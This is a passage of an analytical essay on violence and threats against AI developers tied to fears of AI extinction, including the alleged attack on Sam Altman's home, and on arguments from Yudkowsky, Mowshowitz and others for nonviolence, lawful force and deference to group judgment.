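Anthropic has long described its strategy as a calculated bet. It believes that if powerful AI is coming regardless, companies that care about safety should be at the frontier rather than leave it to those that care less. It defended the February decision with a similar argument, that if a careful company stops alone, the least careful ones set the pace. On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had nevertheless delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, although no particular incident had prompted the delay.

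Working on a technology that one fears isn't necessarily hypocritical. Doctors handle deadly viruses to make vaccines. But virus laboratories have rules about when to stop, and most of those rules come from outside. Anthropic's old commitment was also a rule about when to stop, although the company had written it and could change it. Without it, outsiders can't easily tell what evidence would persuade the company that the bet had failed. A company can argue at any level of danger that somebody else would build the technology anyway, and the argument becomes more persuasive as its rivals become more frightening.

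The delay shows that Anthropic is willing to give up some of its lead, but the company chose the length and can end the delay at any time. Amodei's legislative plan is a better answer to the critics, because it would let a government stop a training run that the company wanted to continue. It would also bind Anthropic's American rivals, which weakens the excuse that stopping only helps reckless competitors, though foreign companies could still race ahead. Until such a law passes, Anthropic decides for itself whether fear of its competitors is a good enough reason to train the next model.

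## Attacks and threats made in the name of stopping AI

Airstrikes on data centres remain a proposal, and only governments could carry them out. But individuals can attack an AI company without a treaty, and prosecutors say one man has already tried to kill Altman. The man denies the charges, and much of the public account of his case comes from prosecutors.

### The disappearance of Sam Kirchner

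Two protest groups with similar names appear in both main cases. PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands in 2023, campaigns lawfully to halt the most dangerous AI development. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, both previously involved in PauseAI, founded Stop AI in 2024. Holly Elmore, who leads the separate organisation PauseAI US, told Goldman (2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI*) that she had kicked them out because they wanted to use illegal civil disobedience. Stop AI then protested at OpenAI's offices, and Reichstadter went to jail for allegedly defying a judge's order to stay away from them. The group still described itself as nonviolent.

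In November 2025, OpenAI told employees at its San Francisco headquarters to shelter in place after callers told the police that Kirchner, 27, was threatening to go to several of the company's offices to "murder people". He had allegedly assaulted one of Stop AI's leaders during an internal dispute in which he reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence. Stop AI said at the time that it had expelled him and warned the police. No attack followed, but Kirchner disappeared and was still missing in mid-April 2026.

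Almost everything known about his state of mind comes from other people, some of whom had just fallen out with him. If they are right, his case fits the idea of distortion better than most, because he had accepted a rule against violence and then gave it up. It is much less clear that fear made him give it up, since a bitter quarrel with his colleagues could have had the same effect.

### The attack on Altman's home

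At about 4 a.m. on April 10, 2026, someone threw an incendiary device at Altman's home in San Francisco and set fire to the top of a gate. The authorities say that less than an hour later Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, hit the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and told security guards he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there. Nobody was injured at either place.

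Associated Press' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reports that state prosecutors accuse the suspect of trying to murder Altman and a security guard, among other crimes, and that he could go to prison for life. Federal prosecutors charged him with damaging property by means of explosives and possessing an unregistered firearm, which carry up to 20 and 10 years in prison respectively. The US attorney promised to treat the attack as domestic terrorism, but neither the federal charges nor the attempted murder charges require proof of a political motive, so a conviction might not establish why he did it.

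The best evidence of motive is a document that police say they found on him. It discussed the danger AI poses to humanity and "our impending extinction", and it listed names and addresses that reportedly belonged to AI executives and investors. *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026) quotes a passage in which the writer says that if he is going to urge others to kill, he must "lead by example" and show he is sincere. The Wall Street Journal also reported online messages in which the suspect called for "Luigi-ing" technology executives, a reference to Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors charged with shooting the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare in 2024. If the suspect wrote the document and the messages, he gave fear of extinction as his reason but took his example from a killing unrelated to AI.

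In April his public defender, Diamond Ward, called the case "a property crime at best" and said he had been in an acute mental health crisis, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). He pleaded not guilty on May 5. Ward told the Associated Press afterwards that her client had publicly advocated peaceful measures against the danger from AI and had no desire to harm anyone. The judge granted her request for a mental health evaluation.

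Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home* describes a bail hearing later that month, where the two sides argued about Moreno-Gama's planning and mental health. The prosecutor said that he had spent weeks arranging a car, a gun and the journey from Texas, and that only luck had prevented a death. Ward said that Moreno-Gama had worked at a pizzeria, had no criminal record, and had started seeing a psychiatrist in February for problems that included psychosis. The prosecutor complained that the defence had blacked out most of the doctor's report it gave her. Judge Kenneth Wine acknowledged that the defendant might be seriously mentally ill, but kept him in jail as a danger to the public.

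These accounts are more compatible than the lawyers suggested, because a person can be psychotic and still plan. In a 2015 study, the researchers Emily Corner and Paul Gill compared terrorists who acted alone with terrorists who belonged to groups. They found that mental illness was far more common among those who acted alone, and that those who were mentally ill were capable of preparing an attack. Moreno-Gama could therefore have been mentally ill despite his weeks of preparation, and his beliefs about AI could have played a part even if he was.

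By July the court had heard that his diagnosis would qualify him for diversion, which can replace prosecution with treatment. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that the defence was not pursuing diversion for the time being, and that the judge set August 19 for a preliminary hearing, at which a judge decides whether the evidence is strong enough for a trial. No outlet appears to have reported a trial, plea bargain or verdict by early December 2026.

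### Gunfire and other threats

Two days after the fire, someone fired a gun near Altman's home. The San Francisco Standard reported an apparent second attack, and police arrested two people on suspicion of negligently firing a weapon. OpenAI then told Fox News that the incident had no connection to Altman and that nothing indicated anyone was targeting his home. The shooting doesn't belong in a count of attacks on AI developers, although people who remember only the first headlines will probably include it.

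Some of the other threats were real but had little to do with extinction. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) describes a man who followed an employee into Anthropic's lobby on April 15 and told a guard that a top executive was "going to be killed". He said he had come to warn someone, and the police made no arrest. The same month, a man who had applied for a job at the company under a false name allegedly threatened to mutilate employees' children. He wanted to punish the company for what he claimed was a theft. Such threats are little evidence of how believing in AI catastrophe affects moral judgment.

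### Thirty-four messages

Reporters soon found that Moreno-Gama had been a member of PauseAI's public server on Discord, a chat service. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemned the attack and described Moreno-Gama's involvement with the group. He had joined the server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages, none of which explicitly called for violence. Moderators had flagged one message as ambiguous and warned him. He had no role in the organisation and had attended none of its events. PauseAI banned him after the attack, and a moderator began deleting his messages, as is usual after a ban, but stopped when the group realised that investigators might need them.

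Goldman quotes one of the 34, from December 2025: "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." Someone might write that before organising a petition or before attacking a house, and hardly any moderator could tell the difference. He had also joined Stop AI's online forum, where, the group says, he introduced himself and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. After a firm yes, he stopped posting, several months before the attack.

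Stop AI gave the right answer, but as a result nobody there heard what he wanted to say. At the time, the group had only a question about the rules, which was too little reason to call the police. If it reported everyone who asked such questions, it would mostly report people who were curious or nervous. The callers in the Kirchner case had much more evidence.

The Future of Life Institute condemned the attack on the day it happened. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, said some members were anxious about being associated with it. But she said she now thought nonviolent organising was even more important, because it gave people "something other than violence to do". PauseAI similarly argued that without peaceful movements there would still be desperate people, acting alone with nobody to restrain them. This is plausible but hard to test. Moreno-Gama had access to two such movements,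 and if the charges are true, neither prevented the attack.

### Who is to blame?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes a newsletter called AI Panic, blames the people who predict doom. She doesn't accuse Elmore of advocating violence. She told Goldman that when prominent people keep insisting that extinction is imminent, some young and anxious followers looking for a purpose will become radicalised, even if nobody tells them to hurt anyone. She thinks the lockdown at OpenAI was a clear warning. Altman also came close to blaming words. Hours after the attack, he wrote that he had underestimated "the power of words and narratives", referring to a critical magazine article about him, though he later regretted his choice of words. In the same post, he called fear and anxiety about AI justified.

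Weiss-Blatt's account is plausible, because a person who believes that a few named executives will soon kill his family has a motive for violence that other people lack. Some survey evidence also supports it. GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026) cites a study that found a "robust association" between fear of technology and support for political violence among American adults. But the study measured fear of technology in general, and supporting violence in a survey is very different from committing it. The association might also arise because people who distrust every institution tend both to fear technology and to support violence.

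Advocates reply that a true warning isn't incitement. Under American law, speech is incitement only if the speaker intends to bring about imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed, and a prediction that superintelligence would kill everyone falls far short of that. But the legal test doesn't settle the moral question. One reader of an essay on the attack pointed out that drunk drivers go to prison for deaths they never intended, because the deaths were foreseeable. By that reasoning, someone who can foresee that a message will provoke an unstable listener to violence shares some responsibility for what the listener does.

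The drunk-driving comparison ignores the benefits of a warning. Nobody benefits much from drunk driving, but a warning about a real danger might save a great many people. A doctor should announce an epidemic even if she can foresee that somebody will blame a foreigner for it and attack him. But she would be at fault if she needlessly named a particular family as the source. The comparison gives people who warn about AI a reason to leave out anything that raises the risk of violence without contributing to the warning, but it doesn't show that they should stop warning.

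The advocates' other reply is that most movements with grave claims stay peaceful. Many millions of Americans believe that abortion kills children, and nearly all of them have done no more than vote, pray and protest. Yet anti-abortion extremists have murdered at least 11 people since 1993, so a movement can be overwhelmingly peaceful and still have a few members or admirers who kill. One victim was George Tiller, a doctor whom opponents had for years called "Tiller the baby killer". The name didn't necessarily cause his murder, but it directed a general moral claim at one man.

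Others put some of the blame on the AI industry. *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026) reports the view that talk of AI as inevitable and disruptive can make people desperate. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, compares today's critics with the Luddites, English textile workers who turned to violence after nobody listened to their complaints about new machinery. He advises engaging with groups that want to regulate or pause AI, and warns against confusing them with people who want to destroy technology. He also thinks it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of groups that want regulation or a pause.

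Blaming only activists for such attacks is hard to reconcile with a 2023 statement in which the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic ranked extinction from AI alongside nuclear war. A frightened young man could have learned about the danger from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, rather than from an activist.

### What to stop saying

Mowshowitz, who believes that AI will probably kill everyone if development continues as it has, wrote the most specific guidance for people who share his fear. In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, he condemns the attack without reservation and says that almost all prominent people worried about AI already speak responsibly. He lists phrases the rest should drop, even if they think them accurate, and phrases he considers acceptable if the speaker believes them.

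| Drop | Keep |
|---|---|
| Calling people "murderers" or "evil", and especially "mass murderer" or "child murderer" | Calling the creation of minds more powerful than humans an existential threat |
| "What did you expect?" | Giving one's own probability of catastrophe |
| Saying that AI companies "brought this on themselves" | Saying that one event will lead to another, if one is very confident that it will |
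| Calling violence the "inevitable result" of nobody stopping the companies | Calling a very advanced AI model a "weapon of mass destruction" |

Mowshowitz also asks people to stop shouting at opponents and accusing them of bad faith. His requests rest on a distinction between saying what an action would cause and blaming the people who take it. He thinks anyone who believes the title of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, should say it, because it describes a consequence, but that they shouldn't call everyone trying to build superintelligence a mass murderer.

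The rule can achieve only so much, because a listener who is told that everyone will die because of what five companies are doing can conclude without help that the people running them are killers. Someone in the middle of a psychotic episode may think so whatever he has read. Still, the rule is easy to follow, since a warning keeps all its content without the word "murderer". Blame also leads more directly than a forecast does to a list of people, like the one in the document that police attributed to Moreno-Gama.

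Some cases don't fit clearly into one column. When Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". He was blaming the companies, but he was also describing fairly exactly what he thinks they are doing, and a rule against such accusations would stop employees from reporting recklessness. His accusation names companies and conduct they could change, and it doesn't suggest that anyone deserves to be hurt.

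Mowshowitz applied his standards to his own side. He agreed with PauseAI that nobody is responsible for everyone who posts on a public server, but said it needed to take the effects of its language more seriously. He thought even its claim to be the peaceful path risked inflaming tensions for little gain.

### Calls for silence

Fear of violence can distort judgment in the same way as fear of AI. After the attack, some people demanded that the warnings about AI stop. One commentator wrote that anyone promoting the idea of AI ending humanity was contributing to the violence and had to stop. Another called for an end to activism by non-experts. Mowshowitz also objects to a post in which, as he reads it, a senior White House official treated talk of what superintelligence would do as incitement.

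Violence against AI developers is a real danger, as Altman's family knows. But a ban on discussing extinction would probably do little to prevent that violence. The fear is already widespread, and someone who believed that AI could kill everyone would go on believing it. He would also hear from fewer people who shared his belief and could tell him not to hurt anyone. A ban would also silence people who had done nothing wrong and, if the warnings are correct, make extinction harder to prevent.

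Critics have every right to ask people to be quiet, which is much milder than prosecuting them. Some people went further. Mowshowitz mentions people who wanted the government to jail those who warn about AI. He also describes supporters of faster development who have called for violence against opponents of AI. They argue that AI will cure diseases, so anyone who delays it is a murderer. The attacker allegedly reasoned the same way, but about saving different people. Marcus said that an investor had called for violence against him.

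### "If you really believed it"

Other critics mocked people worried about AI for being peaceful. In posts that Mowshowitz collected, one person argued that if AI leaders are likely to cause extinction, "assassinations are clearly justified", and that anyone who rejects them can't mean what they say about the risk. Another called the worried people cowards. A third asked Elmore why she didn't go and bomb a data centre.

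Critics argue that people who really believed AI could cause a catastrophe would approve of violence to stop it, so those who reject violence must be lying about the danger. Since the critics also dismiss anyone who does approve of violence as dangerous, they never have to listen to worried people. The argument works only if a large enough danger makes violence both effective and permissible, and the critics offer no reason to think so. Soares answered that high stakes "don't transform bad strategies into good ones", and most people who accept the danger also reject violence, for moral as well as practical reasons.

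Most people who make the argument presumably want to show that the belief is absurd by drawing a monstrous conclusion from it, not to get anybody killed. But a reader who already holds the belief might accept the conclusion instead. The document attributed to Moreno-Gama gives nearly the same reason for acting, that he had to prove he was sincere. There is no evidence that he got the idea from a taunt, and the posts about his attack came too late to influence him. But if warnings deserve scrutiny for what an unstable listener might do with them, a public demand that believers prove their sincerity by killing someone deserves much more scrutiny.

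### Anthropic and the protesters

In September 2026 The American Prospect reported that Anthropic was building an extensive system to monitor activists who oppose the rapid development of AI. The evidence came from job advertisements and interviews with the company's senior security officials. Boguslaw (2026) writes in *Anthropic Is Building a Predictive Surveillance System to Monitor Activists*, his introduction to the investigation, that the company tracks protests near its executives and property, tries to predict incidents, and sometimes reports people to the police before any crime. Krištopaitytė (2026) adds in *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists* that the company lists activism as a "global threat".

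Anthropic did not respond to the Prospect's request for comment. Ulaş (2026) reports in a Turkish news article, *Yapay Zekâ Devinden Tartışma Yaratan Hamle*, that the company rejects the allegations, but Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a detailed answer.

The reported examples are less sinister than the Prospect's term "pre-crime" suggests. Ulaş describes one in which an executive was travelling to a big city where activists planned a protest. An outside risk-detection firm told Anthropic that the protest would begin an hour earlier than planned, so the security team took the executive in through the hotel's service entrance, and nobody stopped the protest. In another, Anthropic reported a user who had told its chatbot that he had a rifle and was targeting Amodei. He later said he was joking. The company refused to give the police the transcript, citing its own policies. Five months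 after the attack on Altman, reporting such a threat seems reasonable, and withholding the transcript showed restraint, even if the police would have preferred to have it.

The larger worry is how much such a system monitors. A company that has received death threats has good reason to know when a crowd will gather outside its offices. It has much less reason to track what peaceful critics say or whom they meet, and a category as broad as "activism" covers both. Trying to predict who will become violent makes this worse, because violent people are so rare that nearly everyone a system flags will be harmless. Suppose one protester in 10,000 is dangerous, and a system catches every dangerous one and wrongly flags only 1 percent of the others. It would flag about 101 of the 10,000, and about 100 of those would be harmless.

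People on such a list couldn't contest it because they wouldn't know about it, and a private company doesn't need a judge's permission to read public posts. Anthropic could reduce the danger without giving up any protection it needs by limiting monitoring to threats and to events near its staff and buildings, deleting records of people who turn out to be harmless, and publishing the number of users it reports to the police. The published evidence shows neither that Anthropic has harmed any peaceful protester nor what prevents it from doing so.

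### What a few cases can show

One alleged attack and one reported threat are enough to show that worry about AI can play a part in violence, but not how often it does. Two-thirds of American adults, roughly 180 million people, see at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. If one in ten million of them became violent in a given year, there would be 18 attackers. That could be a serious security problem even though nearly everyone who sees the risk would have harmed nobody.

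Most of those 180 million people probably rarely think about extinction. The rate among people who think about it every day could be much higher, but nobody knows how many people do.

Cause is even harder to establish than frequency. Moreno-Gama joined PauseAI's server two years before the attack, but the messages there may have frightened him, or he may have joined because he was already frightened. Mowshowitz raises the same question and leaves it open. Illness makes the cause harder still to identify, because the content of delusions often comes from whatever is in the news. A man who became psychotic in another decade might have fixed on communists or satellites. It is also possible that neither the illness nor the belief would have led to violence alone. In that case both were causes, and the question of which one to blame has no answer.

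Whether fear distorted his moral judgment is a separate question. If psychosis changed what he thought was permissible, the attack would be more a symptom than an ethical error, and poor evidence of how the same fear affects people who are well. The trial could help answer this by revealing what he wrote before he became ill and whether he had ever rejected violence. Similar records would also help in Kirchner's case, where the only evidence of a change of mind is what former colleagues reported.

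Opposition to AI will also produce violence for reasons other than fear of catastrophe. Some of the most enthusiastic comments about the attack on Altman came from members of the general public on Instagram who seemed unconcerned with extinction. They reminded Mowshowitz of the people who had cheered the UnitedHealthcare shooting. He predicts that over several years most violence connected with worry about AI will have nothing to do with existential risk. People who lose their jobs or don't want a data centre next door have tangible grievances, and there may soon be many more of these people. If he is right, a count of attacks on AI companies will become a worse and worse measure of fear of catastrophe unless somebody also records what each attacker was afraid of.

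## How those who accept the danger separate urgency from distortion

Most people who expect AI to kill everyone have never attacked anybody, and some have argued at length against violence. Yudkowsky, who is more pessimistic than almost anyone, published *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* within days of the attack on Altman's home. He and others who accept the danger ask roughly five questions about a drastic response: whether it would work, whether any force it uses is lawful, whether its proponents can trust their own reasoning, whether equally informed people would agree, and whether anyone could challenge or reverse it. Nobody seems to have published these as a single checklist, and some come from writers who weren't thinking about AI.

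### Does it work?

Yudkowsky argues against attacks on the grounds that removing one executive or one building would achieve almost nothing. He expects that if Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, tried to shut his laboratory down, Google would fire and replace him. If Google gave up, its researchers would move to other companies, and those companies would buy the chips Google no longer wanted, because Nvidia can't make enough to meet demand.

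Yudkowsky contrasts stopping AI with causes in which small victories add up. Campaigners who stop one coal-fired power station keep that station's carbon out of the air. But if superintelligence would kill everyone, shutting down 5 percent of AI research would only delay everyone's death slightly. Only a ban that holds in every country would help, and no individual can impose one by force. He compares the would-be attacker to a parent who, desperate to cure a child's cancer, kills puppies even though this won't help.

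The weak point in this argument is the word "later". Yudkowsky wants a treaty, which would take years to negotiate, so a delay could be very valuable. An attacker might concede that he can't stop AI but claim that he can delay it by six months. The reply must be that an attack wouldn't cause that delay, or that the lost support would hurt the treaty more than the extra time would help it. Yudkowsky believes both, and for the second he cites statistics showing that nonviolent movements succeed more often than violent ones.

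Most such statistics come from the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan. Their early figures, which Common Dreams (2008) reported, covered 323 campaigns. Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, brought the count up to 2019, by which time 565 campaigns had begun and ended. These are the shares that succeeded:

| | Nonviolent | Violent |
|---|---|---|
| 1900–2006 | 53% | 26% |
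| 1900–2019 | 51% | 26% |
| Since 2010 | Under 34% | 8% |

Yudkowsky reports the statistics correctly, but they cover conflicts quite different from the one over AI. Every campaign in the later count sought to remove a national leader or win independence for a territory, not to get an industry regulated. The violent campaigns were organised armed movements rather than lone attackers. Rebels may also take up arms mainly where peaceful protest looks hopeless, which would make violence look less effective than it is. Chenoweth answers that the gap in success rates remains after accounting for the type of government, its military strength and how harshly it represses people.

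Chenoweth thinks peaceful campaigns succeed more often than violent ones because they tend to be larger and to attract more kinds of people, so that eventually soldiers refuse to shoot or business owners change sides. The average nonviolent campaign of the 1990s involved 2.7 percent of the country's population at its peak. Since 2010 the figure has been 1.3 percent, which Chenoweth thinks helps explain why these campaigns now fail more often. Someone who attacks alone gives up the advantage of numbers.

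Someone who wants a treaty needs public sympathy more than anything else. Orazani, Tabri and colleagues (2021) combined 16 results, from 4,598 participants, on how a movement's tactics affect outsiders' support for it. Nonviolent tactics won more support than violent ones, by a quarter of a standard deviation. If one person had heard about a peaceful movement and another about a violent one, the first would be more supportive about 57 percent of the time. Orazani and colleagues counted peaceful occupations and roadblocks as nonviolent, so their result is not an argument against blocking a company's doors.

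The evidence that violence drives people away is less clear. Support for a movement described as violent was only 0.04 standard deviations lower than for one described neutrally, too little to distinguish from no effect. Evidence from real protests is also mixed. Commons Library's *Protest Movements* cites a study of the American civil rights era in which nonviolent protest was associated with more votes for Democrats and violent protest with more votes for Republicans. But *The Consequences of Violent and Nonviolent Black Lives Matter Protests* (2024) calls the evidence on whether violence helps or harms a movement inconclusive, since violence attracts attention as well as disapproval. *Do Protests Work*, a critical review of this research, found that an earlier survey's conclusions were well supported but that it overstated the strength of some of its evidence.

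There is a good case that peaceful movements do better, but a weaker one that violence always backfires. These studies won't be enough for someone who would refrain from violence only if they were certain it would fail. The better argument against attacking a single AI company is that its rivals would keep developing AI.

### Would it be wrong even if it worked?

Arguing against violence on the grounds that it is ineffective makes the prohibition depend on facts that can change. If only one laboratory in the world could build superintelligence, nobody else was close, and a saboteur could destroy its work for good, Yudkowsky's point about replaceable companies would no longer apply. One of his critics concluded that his views "justify violence of any kind" and that he holds back only because small attacks are inefficient.

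Mowshowitz replies that violence would be immoral even if it were effective. He says nearly everyone already agrees that murder is wrong, so people worried about AI focus on explaining why it wouldn't work. Yudkowsky focuses on this too, because he thinks a moral appeal would persuade only some listeners, whereas the argument that violence won't save anyone should reach them all.

Defending nonviolence purely as a tactic is a sensible way to talk to a potential attacker, but it does little to reassure everybody else, who may hear only that an attack would be a mistake at present. Dahlum's *Moral Logics of Support for Nonviolent Resistance* describes an experiment with more than 5,000 people in 33 countries. They strongly preferred movements that used nonviolent tactics, mainly because they thought nonviolence was morally right rather than because they expected it to succeed. People who make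 only the tactical argument therefore leave out the reason most of their audience cares about.

Mowshowitz asserts his rule against political violence more than he argues for it. He says it has no exceptions, which, taken literally, condemns the German officers who tried to kill Hitler in July 1944. Few people would accept that. He could retreat to a version of threshold deontology, under which political violence is wrong wherever people can still vote, sue and publish. This is weaker than a rule without exceptions, but it easily covers San Francisco in 2026. A flat rule does have one practical advantage over a calculation, since people don't have to reconsider whether violence is justified each time their p(doom) goes up.

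### Is the force lawful, predictable and avoidable?

Yudkowsky's treaty would rest on force, and he thinks it would be dishonest to hide this. In his view, it differs from a firebombing because the people it might hurt can predict and avoid it. In a well-run country, only a few institutions may use force, and ordinary people can learn their rules. He grants that a bullet does the same damage whoever fires it, but people can plan their lives around published laws, not around strangers who might at any moment decide they are a threat to humanity.

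Under such a treaty, Altman, like everyone else, could not legally build superintelligence, and he would be safe from force as long as he complied. Most people who have no theory of the state would recognise the difference between enforcing that ban and attacking him. Because of this difference, Yudkowsky can call in his essay for both military enforcement and Altman's safety without contradicting himself.

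One objection is that states can be lawless too. Since March 2022, Russians have faced up to 15 years in prison for spreading "false information" about the army, and prosecutors have used such laws against people who called the war in Ukraine a war. When nearly everybody breaks some law, officials can choose whom to punish, and nobody can avoid trouble by behaving well. The Sanders–Casar bill has a mild form of this defect because it bans any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence.

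*The Morality of Law* (1964), by the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller, offers a partial fix. Fuller argued that rules count as law only if, among other things, officials publish them, write them clearly, don't apply them to past conduct, don't demand the impossible and follow them in practice. Yudkowsky would probably accept these conditions, since he limits his claim to a "high-functioning" state. Under them, rebels can also have a better claim to the law than the ruler, as the English Parliament thought it had against Charles I in the 1640s.

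A bigger problem is that a law can meet all of Fuller's conditions and still be terrible. If the law required everyone to wear a freedom tag, people would know the rule and could avoid arrest by wearing one and doing nothing suspicious. Yudkowsky's test is good at ruling out vigilantes but nearly useless for ruling out tyranny, and he acknowledges that predictable laws can be unjust.

An airstrike is also more avoidable for some people than for others. A government that has built an illegal data centre can prevent a strike by closing it. The technicians who work there can't, especially if their government hasn't told them about the ultimatum, and neither can people in a neighbouring city, who would be in danger if the strike started a war. A public deadline that gave staff time to leave would partly answer this objection. But people in a country that never agreed to the treaty would still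 experience the "law" as a demand from stronger countries.

### Can people trust their own reasoning?

Someone who is about to do something terrible for a good cause usually feels sure that it is justified. In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that this feeling is very weak evidence that it is. He suggests that humans evolved to believe themselves morally superior to whoever holds power, to seize power for everybody's benefit, and then to use it for themselves. Ancestors who sincerely believed in their cause would have been good at gaining power, and would have left more children once they had it. Yudkowsky calls the human mind "corrupted hardware" because this history leads it to come up with noble reasons for taking power whether or not the reasons are any good.

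Yudkowsky's remedy is to forbid cheating to gain power on the tribe's behalf, whatever the reasons, even if the tribe really would benefit. He considers forbidding it only when it merely *seems* to help, but expects people to answer that in their case it really does. The rule looks absurd to anyone who judges actions by their results, but Yudkowsky defends it by its results because he thinks people who follow it will do less harm than people who trust themselves to spot the exceptions.

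To illustrate the argument with invented numbers, suppose that one in every 1,000 plans to seize power for humanity's sake would help. The person behind the good plan is convinced it would help, and so are 20 percent of the people behind the 999 bad ones. About 201 people are then convinced, and one of them is right. A convinced planner therefore has a 0.5 percent chance of being right, compared with 0.1 percent for planners overall.

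Many people who worry about existential risk thought of this essay in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had donated heavily to work on existential risk, and a jury later convicted him of stealing billions of dollars from customers. Within days of the collapse, Hubinger wrote that fraud in the service of altruism was unacceptable, and linked to Yudkowsky's argument. FTX is an imperfect example, though, because it isn't clear how sincere Bankman-Fried's professed altruism was.

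The essay's evolutionary explanation is plausible, but Yudkowsky offers little evidence for it there, and some revolutionaries, including George Washington, have handed power back. He also makes an exception for machines. If an AI had no inbuilt taste for power and made accurate estimates, he would not be alarmed if it said that killing one person to save five was right. But people with corrupted hardware would have to build that AI and judge whether it shared their faults, and Yudkowsky now thinks that nobody knows how to build superintelligence safely.

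The argument also fits some responses to AI much better than others. It almost perfectly describes the founder who builds superintelligence first, since he believes he is more responsible than his rivals and stands to gain more power than anyone has ever had. It fits a lone attacker less well because he can expect only prison, though he might enjoy thinking of himself as humanity's defender. The writer of the document that police say they found on Moreno-Gama wanted to prove his sincerity, a motive unrelated to whether the act would save anyone.

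Self-distrust can also become an excuse for doing nothing. Yudkowsky imagines creatures with the opposite fault, who overestimate the harm they do to others. Without a rule telling them to look after themselves, they would refuse to breathe for fear of using someone else's oxygen. An official who dreads being called an alarmist is somewhat like them. Distrusting one's own judgment is a strong reason not to grab power or hurt people, but it is not a reason to keep quiet or vote against a pause.

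One warning sign is that someone stops thinking of opponents as people who might be persuaded. *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety*, an online essay, warns that activists make agreement less likely when they tell leaders that their rivals want to destroy them. A reader objected that no compromise is possible with people who insist on building something that will probably destroy humanity, and called them enemies. The reader may be right that somebody has to stop the builders, but a law can do that without anyone judging their character.

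### Would others who know as much agree?

A person who distrusts their own judgment can compare it with other people's. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show why this matters in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They give a general formula for the unilateralist's curse, which makes a dangerous release more likely with each additional company that could make one.

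Suppose an act would do more harm than good, and *N* well-meaning people are each able to do it. Each has a probability *p* of wrongly concluding that it would help. One person therefore holds back with probability 1 − *p*. If they all judge independently, the probability that every one of them holds back is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *N* times, or (1 − *p*)^*N*. The chance that at least one of them acts is what remains:

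1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If people's errors follow a bell curve and the act is harmful by one standard deviation of those errors, each person has about a 16 percent chance of acting wrongly (*p* is about 0.16). The chance that at least one person does so is about 58 percent among five people and 97 percent among twenty. In the model, nobody is selfish or favours action over caution. In the 1850s, plenty of people could have released rabbits in Australia, and it took only one landowner who thought a few could do little harm for it to happen.

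The formula also shows how a movement of very sane people can still produce an attacker. If a million people could attack an AI company, and each had a one-in-100,000 chance of wrongly deciding that an attack would help, at least one of them would almost certainly attack.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. People can share their evidence before acting, though some will still disagree. They can also learn from auctions, where the winner tends to be whoever most overestimated the prize, so sensible bidders bid less than they think it is worth. Someone considering a drastic act that nobody else is willing to do should likewise reason that they are probably the most optimistic person in the group. In one version of the model with four people, each should act only if the benefit looks larger than one standard deviation of their errors. This rule would cut the chance of the harmful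 act above from about 50 percent to 9 percent.

The simplest remedy is to let the group decide, by a vote or by following existing law, while remaining free to think the group is wrong, which Bostrom and colleagues summarize as "comply in action, defy in thought". In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss the dangers together. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, where participants agreed on guidelines for resuming the work.

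The assumption of independence fits people who fear AI poorly, because many of them have read the same books and talk to one another. In the extreme case, where all twenty people make exactly the same error, the chance that somebody acts wrongly falls back to 16 percent. But when one of them is wrong, they all are, and each can find nineteen well-informed people who agree. Approval from fellow worriers is therefore weak evidence, much weaker than approval from someone who has studied the same facts and isn't frightened.

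Who belongs to the group also matters. Bostrom and colleagues discuss whether to consult only those able to act or everyone the act would affect. Only a handful of company heads can decide to train a superintelligence, but the decision would affect 8 billion people, and the two groups could easily disagree about whether to do it.

Requiring everyone's consent is less cautious than it appears, because the curse works in reverse when any one member can block something good. If each of the five permanent members of the Security Council had a 16 percent chance of wrongly opposing a beneficial measure, the chance of a mistaken veto would again be 58 percent. The chance would be much higher for a treaty that needed every country's signature.

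Deference does harm when the lone dissenter is right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers in 1971, revealing how badly the Vietnam War was going. Most of the officials who could have leaked them presumably thought he shouldn't, so under a rule of deference he would have stayed silent. Bostrom and colleagues reply that the wider public might have voted for the leak, and that people remember mavericks who turned out to be right more readily than those who did damage. They also concede that where people are already too deferential, more deference would make things worse.

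Ellsberg gave the public evidence and let it draw its own conclusions, whereas someone who destroys a laboratory makes the decision for everyone. The rule of deference should therefore restrict force more than speech. An employee who believes that an AI company is hiding a lethal danger has a much stronger case for publishing the test results than for sabotaging the model, even if every colleague objects to both.

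### Can anyone challenge it or undo it?

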